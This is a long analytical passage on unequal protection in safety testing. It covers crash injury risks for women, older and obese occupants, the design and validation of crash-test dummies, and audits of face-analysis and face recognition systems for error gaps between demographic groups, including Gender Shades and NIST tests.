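An earlier version of the study, published in 2023, used the wrong comparison group. To estimate the odds of a moderate head injury, the team compared people who had one only with people who had a minor head injury. They should have compared them with everyone else, including people whose heads were unhurt. The 2023 results were split fairly evenly between the sexes. After the team corrected the error and made some other improvements, most of the estimates moved towards higher odds for women.

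In its press release on the 2026 results, NHTSA reported that women had a "46% higher injury risk in frontal crashes", 55% higher in rollovers, and, in frontal crashes, 62% higher for lower-limb injuries and 128% higher for foot and ankle injuries. These figures are odds ratios of 1.46, 1.55, 1.62 and 2.28, relabelled as risks. The mistake makes only a modest difference here. About 6% of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, so women's risk was roughly 42% higher, rather than 46%. In rollovers, where about 13% of men had such an injury, it was about 44% higher, rather than 55%.

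Other parts of the release strayed further from the evidence. It quoted the 2.9% gap in deaths without its interval of ± 9.8. Its headline presented the study as confirming the need for a new female dummy, although Craig and colleagues had not tried to identify the causes of the gap or propose remedies.

### Cars, crashes or bodies

Researchers in this field disagree about why women face a greater risk of injury. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, argue that much of the gap comes from the vehicles women drive and the kinds of crashes they are in. In *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*, more than 20% of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also tended to drive heavier vehicles within each class. When one car hit the back or side of another, men were more likely to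 be driving the striking car, which is the safer one to be in.

Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, tested how much these differences matter. In all the frontal crashes they studied, women had 3.1 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury and 1.9 times the odds of a serious or worse one. When they kept only single-vehicle crashes and collisions between vehicles of similar size and weight in which the air bags had deployed, the odds ratio fell to 2.2 for moderate or worse injuries and to 0.98, almost no difference, for serious or worse ones.

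Matching the crashes removed the whole gap in serious injuries but less than half of the excess odds of moderate ones. The remaining difference was mostly in leg and foot injuries. IIHS reported that women in the matched crashes were still more than two and a half times as likely as men to have a moderate leg injury, and about 70% more likely to have a serious one.

Other researchers put more weight on women's bodies and how restraints fit them. Women's wider hips can change how a belt sits, their necks resist bending less well, and their bone structure can differ. This doesn't prove that any one of these features causes the extra injuries, but whiplash provides a more direct test of design. In the late 1990s, many carmakers fitted a head restraint that moves during a rear impact. According to Consumer Reports, it cut the most serious whiplash injuries by up to 70% for men but didn't reduce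 them for women. A rival design, used mainly by Volvo, also absorbs energy in the seat back, and it helped both sexes, with slightly more benefit for women.

Researchers who stress physiology can also cite the double-pair studies, because vehicle size can hardly explain why women die more often than men sitting in the same car. This is a good argument for older cars, where the gap in deaths was large and precisely measured, but a much weaker one for the newest cars. Abrams and Bass likewise concluded that known differences between the sexes do not explain young women's extra risk, and they called for broader testing.

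In the IIHS article *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, Jermakian (2022) accepts that the leg injuries are real but doubts that a smaller version of the current dummy would reveal anything new about them. Jermakian argues that researchers first need to learn how those injuries happen, and that in the meantime automatic braking and devices that limit speeding would protect women in lighter cars from the vehicles that hit them. These measures are sensible, but they don't help a woman whose car hits a tree, and the matched comparison in which the leg injuries remained included such crashes.

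The fall in the death gap is some of the best evidence that design matters. Among belted occupants, women's extra risk of death was 21.0% in vehicles without air bags. It was 5.8% in vehicles with air bags, pretensioners, which pull the belt tight as the crash begins, and load limiters, which let some of the belt out before it presses too hard on the chest. Newer vehicles differ in many other ways, so the belts and air bags may not explain the whole drop, but a gap that shrinks with better engineering can't be fixed by biology. The trend is less clear for injuries. Craig and colleagues compared vehicles from before and after model year 2009 in 36 models. The gap shrank in 21 of them, but only one of those changes was statistically significant.

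Adjusting for body size raises another problem, because women and men differ in height. Among the people whose height investigators recorded, only 474 of about 18,600 in the tallest group were women, so a model that compares women and men of equal height relies on a few unusual people. It also attributes any harm from sitting close to the wheel to height rather than sex. Height had no consistent effect in these models, so adjusting for it probably hid little. But a regulator who wants to protect women needs to know how they fare at their actual heights.

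In frontal crashes, vehicle size and crash type seem to explain most of the difference in serious injuries between women and men, but they do not explain the moderate injuries to women's legs and feet. Case reviews also suggest that personal factors, such as age, height, belt use and seat position, matter more for women, even in recent cars. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) describes a study of people who died in frontal crashes despite modern restraints. Such factors played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men.

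### Age and body mass

The differences by age are much larger. Kahane estimated in 2013 that a 75-year-old driver is about five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old in a similar crash. The coefficients published by Noh and colleagues imply a similar ratio, about six for a man driving with a 35-year-old male passenger.

Craig and colleagues found the same pattern using regression. In front, side and rear crashes combined, the odds of death were 7.72 times as high for people aged 65 or over as for those aged 13 to 24 (interval 5.90 to 10.09). The odds of a moderate or worse chest injury were about ten times as high. The older group did significantly worse on all 25 outcomes, while women did significantly worse than men on 12. The age contrast is exaggerated because it compares the oldest people with the youngest, whereas a comparison by sex splits the population roughly in half. Yet even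 people aged 45 to 54 had about twice the youngest group's odds of death.

Body mass also matters, mainly in frontal crashes. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and 30 or more counts as obese. In frontal crashes, the odds of death were 1.86 times as high for obese occupants as for those with an index between 18.5 and 25, and obese occupants had significantly higher odds for 16 of the 25 outcomes. Occupants with an index between 25 and 30 hardly differed from the 18.5 to 25 group. Height or weight was missing for about a third of occupants, so these results depend heavily on the borrowed values.

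The gap between women and men has received more public attention than the larger gaps between age groups. In its 2026 press release, NHTSA gave four percentages for women's extra risk and none for age, although the same study contained far larger ratios for age. In 2021 a U.S. House committee told NHTSA to report on gender disparities in crash testing and to make frontal tests equitable for male and female drivers. The committee made no similar request for older people in that passage.

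Part of the reason may be that women are nearly half of the occupants in the crash data, while people over 65 are only about 8%. Blame probably matters too. Critics such as Caroline Criado-Perez, who wrote *Invisible Women*, could hold regulators responsible for choosing a male dummy, while frail bones in old age look more like bad luck.

That distinction is weaker than it seems, because engineers decide how hard a seat belt may press on a chest, and a limit that suits a young man's ribs may be too high for a 75-year-old's. The size of a gap doesn't show how much of it better design could remove, which is a reason to investigate the age gap rather than accept it. GAO found in 2023 that NHTSA had known about the greater risks to women and older people for at least two decades and had not finished addressing either.

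## Laboratory crash tests: what changes when the test body changes

The collisions in crash records are never quite alike, even when analysts match them carefully. In a laboratory, engineers can repeat nearly the same crash and change only the body in the seat. But they can't put a living person through a severe crash, so each result depends on how well a dummy or computer model represents a human body.

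### From a sensor reading to an injury

Crash-test dummies don't sustain human injuries, so researchers use cadavers to learn what a dummy's readings mean. They put a cadaver through an impact of known severity and examine it for fractures and organ damage, then put the dummy through the same impact. NHTSA uses these matched pairs to assess the dummy's biofidelity by comparing how the two bodies moved and what forces they experienced. It also matches the dummy's readings with the cadaver's injuries to get the data for an injury risk curve.

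A common form for such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

where x is the dummy's reading, p is the probability of injury, m is the reading at which that probability reaches 50%, and s sets how gradually the risk rises. The regulator then picks a reading as the legal limit. For the star ratings, NHTSA converts the probabilities into a relative risk and then into stars.

The curves depend on which cadavers researchers were able to test. According to GAO, most cadavers in past research resembled the 50th percentile male. Researchers generally treat tests on dead children as taboo, so engineers scaled the limits for child dummies down from adult ones. Researchers are still collecting data on women. *Comparison of Female and Male Post Mortem Human Subject Kinematic Responses* (2026) describes tests on twelve small female cadavers in rear-facing seats at 56 km/h, for comparison with earlier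 tests on men.

Engineers who scale a limit assume that a small woman's body is a smaller version of a man's, with the same strength for its size. In an invented example, they allow the small female dummy 32 mm of chest compression, using a scaled curve with m at 40 mm and s at 5 mm. The risk at that limit is about 17%, but if the true value of m for small women is 35 mm, the risk is about 35%. An error of this kind would let a car pass the test while exposing small women to about twice the intended risk, and crashing more cars with the same dummy would not reveal it.

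### How closely the small female dummy matches a woman

Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*, scored the current small female dummy and its intended replacement, the THOR-05F, against cadaver tests. The score is roughly the gap between the dummy's response and the average cadaver's, relative to how much the cadavers differ. Lower scores are better, and the team's target for the chest was below 2.

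| Body region | Current small female dummy | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The current dummy scores below 2 only for the head. NHTSA's summary sheet *THOR 5th Percentile Female* grades the current dummy "Poor" in the other five body regions. Its average score of 2.66 makes it look better than it is at the chest, where engineers need good readings to tune seat belts.

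The new dummy's chest score has its own weakness, because it relies partly on data from male bodies. For the upper chest, Hutter and colleagues used responses from six small female cadavers, and the THOR-05F scored between 1.70 and 1.89. For the lower chest, they used responses scaled down from seven mid-sized male cadavers, and it scored 1.51 and 0.48. The scores against female bodies are worse, and although they are still below 2 and far better than the old dummy's, they are closer to 2 than the overall figure suggests.

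The current dummy also has only one chest sensor, and federal standards don't specify where the belt must lie on an adult dummy. GAO points out that a carmaker could route the belt away from the sensor and get a lower reading without making the car safer. Being able to do this also weakens the incentive to install better belts that spread the load, which would help older people most. NHTSA left the position open because a required position might not match how belts lie on real people.

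The missing sensors in the lower legs are harder to defend. In 2002 NHTSA saw "considerable merit" in dummies with instrumented lower legs, including a small female dummy, but it did not pursue the proposal and later turned to the THOR dummies.

### Which dummy sits in which seat

After 2000, the federal tests included a small female dummy, but as of GAO's 2023 audit they did not use it in every seat or every test.

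| Crash test | Small female in the driver's seat for certification? | Small female in the driver's seat for star ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Full frontal | Yes | No |
| Offset frontal, striking part of the front | Yes | No such test |
| Side, struck by a moving barrier | No | No |
| Side, into a pole | Yes | Yes |

In the frontal rating test, a mid-sized male dummy sits in the driver's seat and a small female dummy sits in the front passenger seat, where it also represents older children. NHTSA officials told GAO that this arrangement covered a wide range of people without the cost of extra tests. But more women drive now than when the rating began, and the driver's frontal score shown to buyers still comes from a male dummy. The female dummy is in the driver's seat in the certification test, which is pass/fail.

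Frontal tests also use only one seat position for each dummy, fully forward for the small female and halfway along the track for the male. Carmakers can therefore tune the restraints to two positions that most people don't use. In NHTSA's earlier tests with an Acura, moving the seat three inches changed a failing neck score to a passing one.

No federal frontal test had a dummy in the back seat, although frontal crashes made up almost 60% of all crashes in 2020. Safety groups told GAO that, as a result, rear seats are less likely to have advanced belts, and that the people who ride there are often children or older adults. By contrast, the Australasian rating has put small female dummies in both the driver's seat and a rear seat in its full-width frontal test since 2018, according to WhichCar.

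### The side-impact test that AI researchers cite

In 2003 NHTSA found that smaller occupants were more likely than mid-sized men to suffer serious injuries in side impacts. From 2009 it required a small female dummy in the driver's seat for the side pole test, which imitates a car sliding into a tree or utility pole. NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit side air bags that also protect shorter people.

This is the history behind Mitchell and colleagues' comparison in "Model Cards for Model Reporting". They described the affected group as women, but NHTSA chose the dummy because people 5 feet 4 inches or shorter suffered a disproportionate share of serious and fatal injuries. As with frontal air bags, the cause of the harm defines the group better than sex does, because height determines where a person's head is relative to the side air bag.

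The change probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. Citing the 2022 analysis by Noh and colleagues, GAO reports that women's extra risk of death falls close to zero in vehicles with side air bags. But the same analysis found a clearly higher risk for women in 2010–2020 models when the crash struck their own side of the vehicle. Both results can be true if the first covers crashes from every direction, but then it is weak evidence about side impacts.

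GAO also cites Fu, Lee and Huang (2021), who found that women's risk of severe injury in Florida crashes fell after NHTSA began requiring the small female dummy in frontal tests. But cars changed in many other ways over the same years, so the requirement may not explain the drop.

### What the GAO audit established

For its 2023 audit, GAO reviewed 28 publications and interviewed 26 carmakers, researchers and other interested parties. It found that NHTSA had announced many plans and not finished them. In 2013, NHTSA expected to decide on an advanced male dummy for frontal ratings that year and on a small female one in 2014. By January 2023 it had adopted neither. A research plan for older people lapsed in 2018. NHTSA had also raised the idea of a "silver car" rating for older buyers and a family rating with child dummies in the back seat, but neither went ahead. Both would have given buyers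 something close to separate results for these groups.

NHTSA officials said they had developed the advanced male dummy first because most of the people killed are men and because the sensors were difficult to fit into a smaller body. Prioritizing work by total deaths has the same flaw as an aggregate metric, since it ignores who is worse protected in the same crash.

An audit like this is good evidence of what an agency did and when, but not of how many injuries the delays caused. GAO also warned that its interviews don't represent the whole industry. It recommended a plan with dates and public explanations, though it admitted that the plan might not speed up the work. NHTSA agreed with the recommendation.

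### People outside the car

The American rating programme left out pedestrians for most of its history. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced the first results on 18 September 2026, 48 years after the ratings began. Testers fire child and adult headforms at the bonnet and windscreen area, an upper leg form at the bonnet's front edge and a full lower-limb form at the bumper. In the first round, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria.

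NHTSA did not say how many models had failed or had no results, so the 102 passes don't give a pass rate. Each model's page shows whether it passed, failed, has a rating pending or has no submitted result. This is much better than no information, but a single pass doesn't show buyers whether the car protects a child pedestrian's head as well as an adult's, even though the testers used a headform for each.

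### The same seat with an average woman and an average man

In a rear impact, the seat pushes the torso forward while the head lags behind, and the neck bends. Rear-impact tests normally use the BioRID II, a 50th percentile male dummy. *Improvement and Evaluation of the 50th Percentile Female Prototype Rear Impact Dummy* notes that this dummy is as tall and heavy as a woman at about the 90th to 95th percentile. The paper describes an average female counterpart with a less stiff upper torso and a more realistic spine, which was checked against sled tests on female volunteers.

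Svensson's 16 km/h tests, in which the average female and male dummies responded differently, used seats from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4. Svensson, Astrid Linder and Anders Kullgren chose those seats because their records of protecting women and men from neck injury differed significantly. They wanted to see whether laboratory tests could reproduce a difference known from real crashes.

Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, looked more closely at the Saab seat, which has one of the moving head restraints that protected men better than women in real crashes. The team ran six sled tests and calculated the usual neck injury criterion,

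NIC = 0.2a + v²

where a and v are the acceleration and speed of the base of the neck relative to the top. Both dummies stayed well below the recommended limit of 15 m²/s², so the seat would have passed for women as well as men. The difference appeared in a version of the criterion for the opposite movement, with the head going forward relative to the torso. There the female dummy's value was almost twice the male's. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the restraint may push an average woman's head forward instead of just catching it.

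If that is right, testers needed both a female dummy and a way to measure the movement that may cause the harm. Six tests with a prototype dummy can't prove that this push injured women in real crashes, but the explanation is specific enough for other researchers to check.

Two seats are enough to disprove the rule that the male dummy's result always holds for women, since that takes only one clear exception. They can't show how often the rule fails, because the researchers picked seats with a known difference. They are also weak evidence that the pair of dummies can predict which sex a new seat will protect better, because a coin toss for each seat would get both right one time in four.

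Tests on newer seats suggest the difference isn't confined to old designs. GlobalAutoRegs' *EuroNCAP whiplash tests with EVARID* (2026) summarises tests by Euro NCAP, the European car rating programme, on seats from 2024 and 2025. The prototype dummy representing an average woman reached the head restraint earlier than the male dummy but stayed in contact with it for less time. Its neck forces were higher, and in several cases so was its neck injury criterion. There is little injury data for seats this new, so it is unclear whether the higher readings mean more injuries. The prototype still needs repeatability tests.

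A US study, IIHS (2026), has the opposite gap. It tested seats from 36 recent models at three impact speeds and looked for readings that correlated with higher rates of injury claims. This sample is far better for learning which measurements matter, and the study led to a new whiplash rating, but that rating uses only the BioRID II. The obvious next step is to repeat the comparison with both dummies and with injury records for each sex.

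### The THOR-05F: a long wait for a better dummy

NHPR's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports traced campaigners' calls for an accurate female dummy back to 1980. Between 2015 and 2018, NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes of the THOR-05F, a new 5th percentile female dummy for frontal crashes. The prototypes held up fairly well in the front seats in six full-vehicle crashes, but they had problems in the back seats.

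In a 35 mph sled test, using a rear seat belt with neither a pretensioner nor a load limiter, the load on the female dummy's chest permanently bent ribs, broke instruments and caused data loss. A stiffer chest would survive more crashes but respond less like a woman's. Engineers changed the materials, shape and sensor positions, and the redesigned dummy went through the same test without major damage. Its biofidelity score for the chest worsened only from 1.4 to 1.5.

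NHTSA next checked repeatability, meaning that one dummy gives similar readings in identical tests, and reproducibility, meaning that different dummies do so too. It tested three dummies in its own laboratory and had three outside laboratories test one of them, which made six series. Each series had 19 impacts, from blows to the face to twists of the ankle, and technicians ran each impact five times, for a total of 570 tests. The standard deviation of each reading had to be no more than 10% of the mean. In the upper chest test, for example, the average force was 1,995 newtons with a standard deviation of 89, or 4.5%. Every reading met the requirement, and the highest variation was 9.5%, for the face.

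These tests show that the THOR-05F's measurements are consistent, which a regulator needs if a car's failing result might be disputed in court. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a dummy can produce the same wrong measurement 570 times. The evidence for accuracy comes from the cadaver comparisons, and full-body sled tests of that kind were still under way in January 2026.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) announced the female dummy's specifications on 20 November 2025. The dummy has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. Manufacturers could now build it and carmakers could start using it, but NHTSA will consider it for ratings and certification only after a final rule. The headline of NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female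 crash test dummies* is therefore premature, and the article itself expects the dummy to be used in new car testing no earlier than 2027 or 2028.

The first formal step is a proposed rule, which has been delayed repeatedly. When GAO finished its audit, NHTSA planned to publish the proposal in 2023. Humanetics' *US Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Confirms THOR-50M Final Rule* lists a delay from September 2024 to May 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026. The old dummy is still used in frontal certification, and NHTSA revised the dummy's specifications as recently as January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025).

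NHTSA is also still developing the injury criteria needed to turn the new leg and chest readings into a limit or a star rating. A matching small female dummy for side impacts is further behind. In early tests, its chest was not lifelike enough and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the flesh. The first redesigned parts then broke.

### Would a better dummy exaggerate injuries?

Some American carmakers have objected that the new dummies may overstate the risk of injury and make good belts and air bags look worse than they are. This error would cause harm if designers weakened an effective restraint to improve a misleading score.

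But a higher reading doesn't necessarily exaggerate the risk of injury. If the new dummy's chest compresses further than the old one's in the same crash, a risk curve fitted to the new dummy can account for the difference. Risk estimates can be wrong if testers apply one dummy's limits to another, or fit a curve to too few bodies. NHTSA plans to crash the same car models with the old and new small female dummies and compare the estimated risks, which should reveal limits that are far too strict or too lenient.

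Three researchers told GAO that the current dummies err in the other direction, predicting fewer injuries and deaths than people suffer in real crashes. The objection is a good reason to finish the injury criteria before using the THOR-05F to fail cars, but not to keep a dummy that scores 4.25 at the chest.

### Small, average or both

NHTSA defends its choice of sizes as a "bookend" approach, a term it used in the Federal Register (2023). It reasons that a car that protects both an average man and a small woman should also protect the people between them. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of crash tests. An average woman lies between the two dummies in height and weight, and tests with the small female dummy reveal dangers, such as sitting close to an air bag, that tests with an average one could miss.

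The argument holds only if risk changes steadily with size and size is the main difference between bodies. A restraint tuned to two bodies could protect a third, between them in size, less well, and two male-shaped dummies can't represent a differently shaped pelvis. The two dummies also leave out anyone heavier than the male dummy.

Carlsson and colleagues recommend using average male and female dummies in rear-impact tests, because together they cover most adults. Their results don't refute the bookend approach, since current whiplash tests use only an average male dummy and no small one. It is still unclear whether frontal tests need an average female dummy. NHTSA is collecting cadaver data that could help it decide whether to build one. The THOR-05F won't answer the question, because it too represents a very small woman.

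### Simulated bodies

Engineers can simulate crashes with many more bodies than a laboratory can afford to test. They divide a digital human body into thousands of small elements, give each the stiffness and strength of bone, muscle or fat, and calculate how the elements move and deform in a crash. They can then change the passenger's age, weight or seat position and run the simulation again.

NHTSA helps fund a consortium, founded in 2006, that has built computer models of women and men of several sizes. The agency is now supporting a model of an average woman. In one project, researchers used CT scans to vary the shape of the ribs and pelvis. In another, they compared women's and men's ankle injuries while changing the crash speed, the distance from knee to dashboard and the stiffness of the brake pedal. A laboratory would need a long and expensive series of crashes to separate the effects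 of those factors.

But researchers need to check a simulation by comparing the digital body with cadavers in the same impact, and the digital car with a physical crash. The shortage of female cadavers therefore limits the models as well as the dummies. NHTSA says it still needs frontal sled tests with average-sized women to validate its average female model, and it is collecting data from older and obese women for other models.

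For official ratings, a regulator would need the carmaker's own digital model of the car. NHTSA officials told GAO that companies might refuse to share their models, and that NHTSA couldn't verify them if they did.

Some rating programmes have started using simulation anyway, at first for limited purposes. By the time of GAO's 2023 report, Euro NCAP was using it to assess pedestrian safety. IIHS's *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Rating Guidelines* (2026) accepts either physical or simulated seat tests, and IIHS's draft *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Test Protocol* (2026) sets out a physical test for carmakers that submit verification data.

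In 2027, China's rating will add simulated whiplash tests with an average female dummy, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Virtual Testing Research on Rear Impact Occupant Protection* (2026). The female dummy's injury limits are 20% lower than the male dummy's. It will sit in the second row, while the male dummy stays in the driver's seat. The researchers point out that women in their rear-impact data often sat in the back, which is a fair reason to test that seat with a female dummy, but the tests won't measure how well the driver's seat protects women.

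A physical test also checks a simulation only for the type of body used in the test. If a simulated seat behaves like the real one under an average man, engineers have good reason to trust it for a slightly different impact with the same man, but less reason to trust it for a lighter woman, who presses into the seat at different points and may not trigger a moving head restraint in the same way. Simulation can greatly reduce the number of physical crash tests, but each new type of body still needs some.

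## Audits of AI systems on test sets built to compare groups

An auditor can test whether an AI system fails more often on some groups by collecting enough cases from each group, giving the system the same task every time, and comparing the error rates. Ordinary test sets seldom allow this because their makers take whatever mix of cases is easy to collect. If a group supplies only 20 of 500 cases, each mistake changes its error rate by five percentage points.

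A balanced test set doesn't have the same mix of groups as the users, so its overall score is less useful than the rates for each group, which anyone can reweight to match a particular population.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. It first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. The first set, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse benchmark, included only 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people.

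Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because skin colour differs sharply between the African and Nordic countries. Three people labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the scale into two halves, lighter and darker, partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one point. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set, or about 270 people.

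In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product misclassified.

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
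| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ row shows why the intersectional groups matter. Face++ classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, but its error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole was 16.5%, which on its own would suggest a problem with dark skin.

The overall score also depended heavily on the test set. If the same group error rates applied to the government benchmark, which is 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men, overall error would be about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM.

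Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether differences in photo quality could explain the gap by looking at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group, and none of the men or lighter-skinned women. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. The result doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape, or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data, may have played a part.

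### What the vendors did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, before publication and without naming any company in the paper. All three released new versions of their systems within about seven months. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the three companies' systems again on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon's and Kairos's.

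The gap in error rate between the worst and best groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so these companies improved the product for darker-skinned women without making it worse for most people. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

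Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and these results can't show that only the companies named in the audit improved. The audit still likely prompted at least some of the work, given the timing and the fact that both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates.

The new scores may also overstate how well the products work. The auditors had not shared the portraits, but their paper described the set well enough for a company to rebuild it and tune a product to it. Improvement on parliamentary portraits might not carry over to other photographs.

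A group's error rate can also mislead when it leaves out low-confidence answers. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Gender Shades had found that the software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule is likely to exclude more of their faces than any other group's, including many that are hard to classify.

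The repairs also raised a problem of consent, because IBM sought more varied training data by collecting faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without agreeing to this use. In June 2020, during the protests over racial inequality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to the police. By then the debate had moved from error rates to whether the police should have the technology at all, a question that comparing results by group could not settle.

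### False matches and missed matches

Guessing gender from a face is a different task from recognising a person, and progress on one may not help the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs from US government databases.

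A recognition algorithm compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. A false non-match is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false match is a match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

An overall accuracy figure combines missed matches and false matches. Suppose a face recognition system misses 3% of true matches and makes 1% false matches for one group, but misses 1% and makes 3% false matches for another. Averaging the two rates gives 2% for both groups. But at a stadium that checks faces against a list of banned people, people in the second group who aren't on the list would be stopped three times as often as those in the first. A missed match matters more to someone trying to unlock a phone or pass a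 border gate, and it may help someone photographed at a crime scene.

Missed matches and false matches also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on the photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an odd angle. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible reason, according to NIST, is that the training data contains too few examples of some groups. A better camera could therefore close the gap in missed matches without changing the gap in false matches.

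In the 2019 tests, the large gaps were in false matches. When algorithms compared one photograph with another, the false match rate for Asian and African American faces was often 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that not every algorithm showed this pattern, and that the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

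Newer results follow the same pattern. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, showed the false match rates of a March 2023 algorithm at a single threshold. The rates were about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first. Some Chinese algorithms, however, have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits the idea that training data is part of the cause.

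Even 1 in 16,000 sounds negligible until the system searches a list. If the list has N people and each comparison has a false match rate m, the chance that a search for someone who isn't on the list produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

which is close to N × m when that product is small. Grother takes a casino with 500 known cheats on file and a false match rate of one in a million. About 1 visitor in 2,000 is wrongly flagged, or five a day if 10,000 people come in. For a group whose false match rate is a hundred times higher, it is about 1 visitor in 20. Some search algorithms don't work by separate comparisons, and for those the formula fails and testers have to measure searches directly.

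NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports searches of some 858,000 photographs against a database of about 350,000 people. The groups are women and men born in four regions, because NIST has records of country of birth but not ethnicity. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. Part of that gap arose because the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. When each group's rate is divided by the number of women from that group in the database, the rate for East Asian women is still about 60 times as high. Another algorithm in the same test kept the rates within a factor of three.

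At the end of 2025, NIST judged that the leading algorithms were very accurate but that their errors were still uneven across groups, with more false positives for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young. Some developers have reduced these gaps since 2019. NIST also publishes two measures of unevenness for each algorithm. One is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, and the other is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Both help buyers compare products, but an algorithm that failed every group equally badly would get a perfect score, so buyers also need the error rates.

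A system usually applies one threshold to everybody, since the identity of the person in the photograph isn't known in advance. NIST advises operators to set the threshold so that false positives stay acceptably rare in the group where they are most common. In effect, this makes the worst-group result the design target, but it also means the system will miss more true matches in every group.

### The UK police search system

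British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. An officer submits an image, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces for people to check. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm the police were using, made by Cognitec.

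The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It mixed these with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who weren't.

With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. A study that reported only this result would have missed the differences between groups, which appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and varied with the threshold it used.

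| | False positives, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.9 | Correct person returned, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At a setting of 0.8, searches for Black people who weren't in the database were over a hundred times as likely to return a false match as searches for white people who weren't in it. At 0.9, the system returned no false matches, but a different gap appeared. It missed 13% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 2% of the Asian volunteers. Any assessment of whether the software is biased therefore has to specify the setting and the type of error.

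The 5.5% for Black people averages two very different rates, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Results were also worse for young people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

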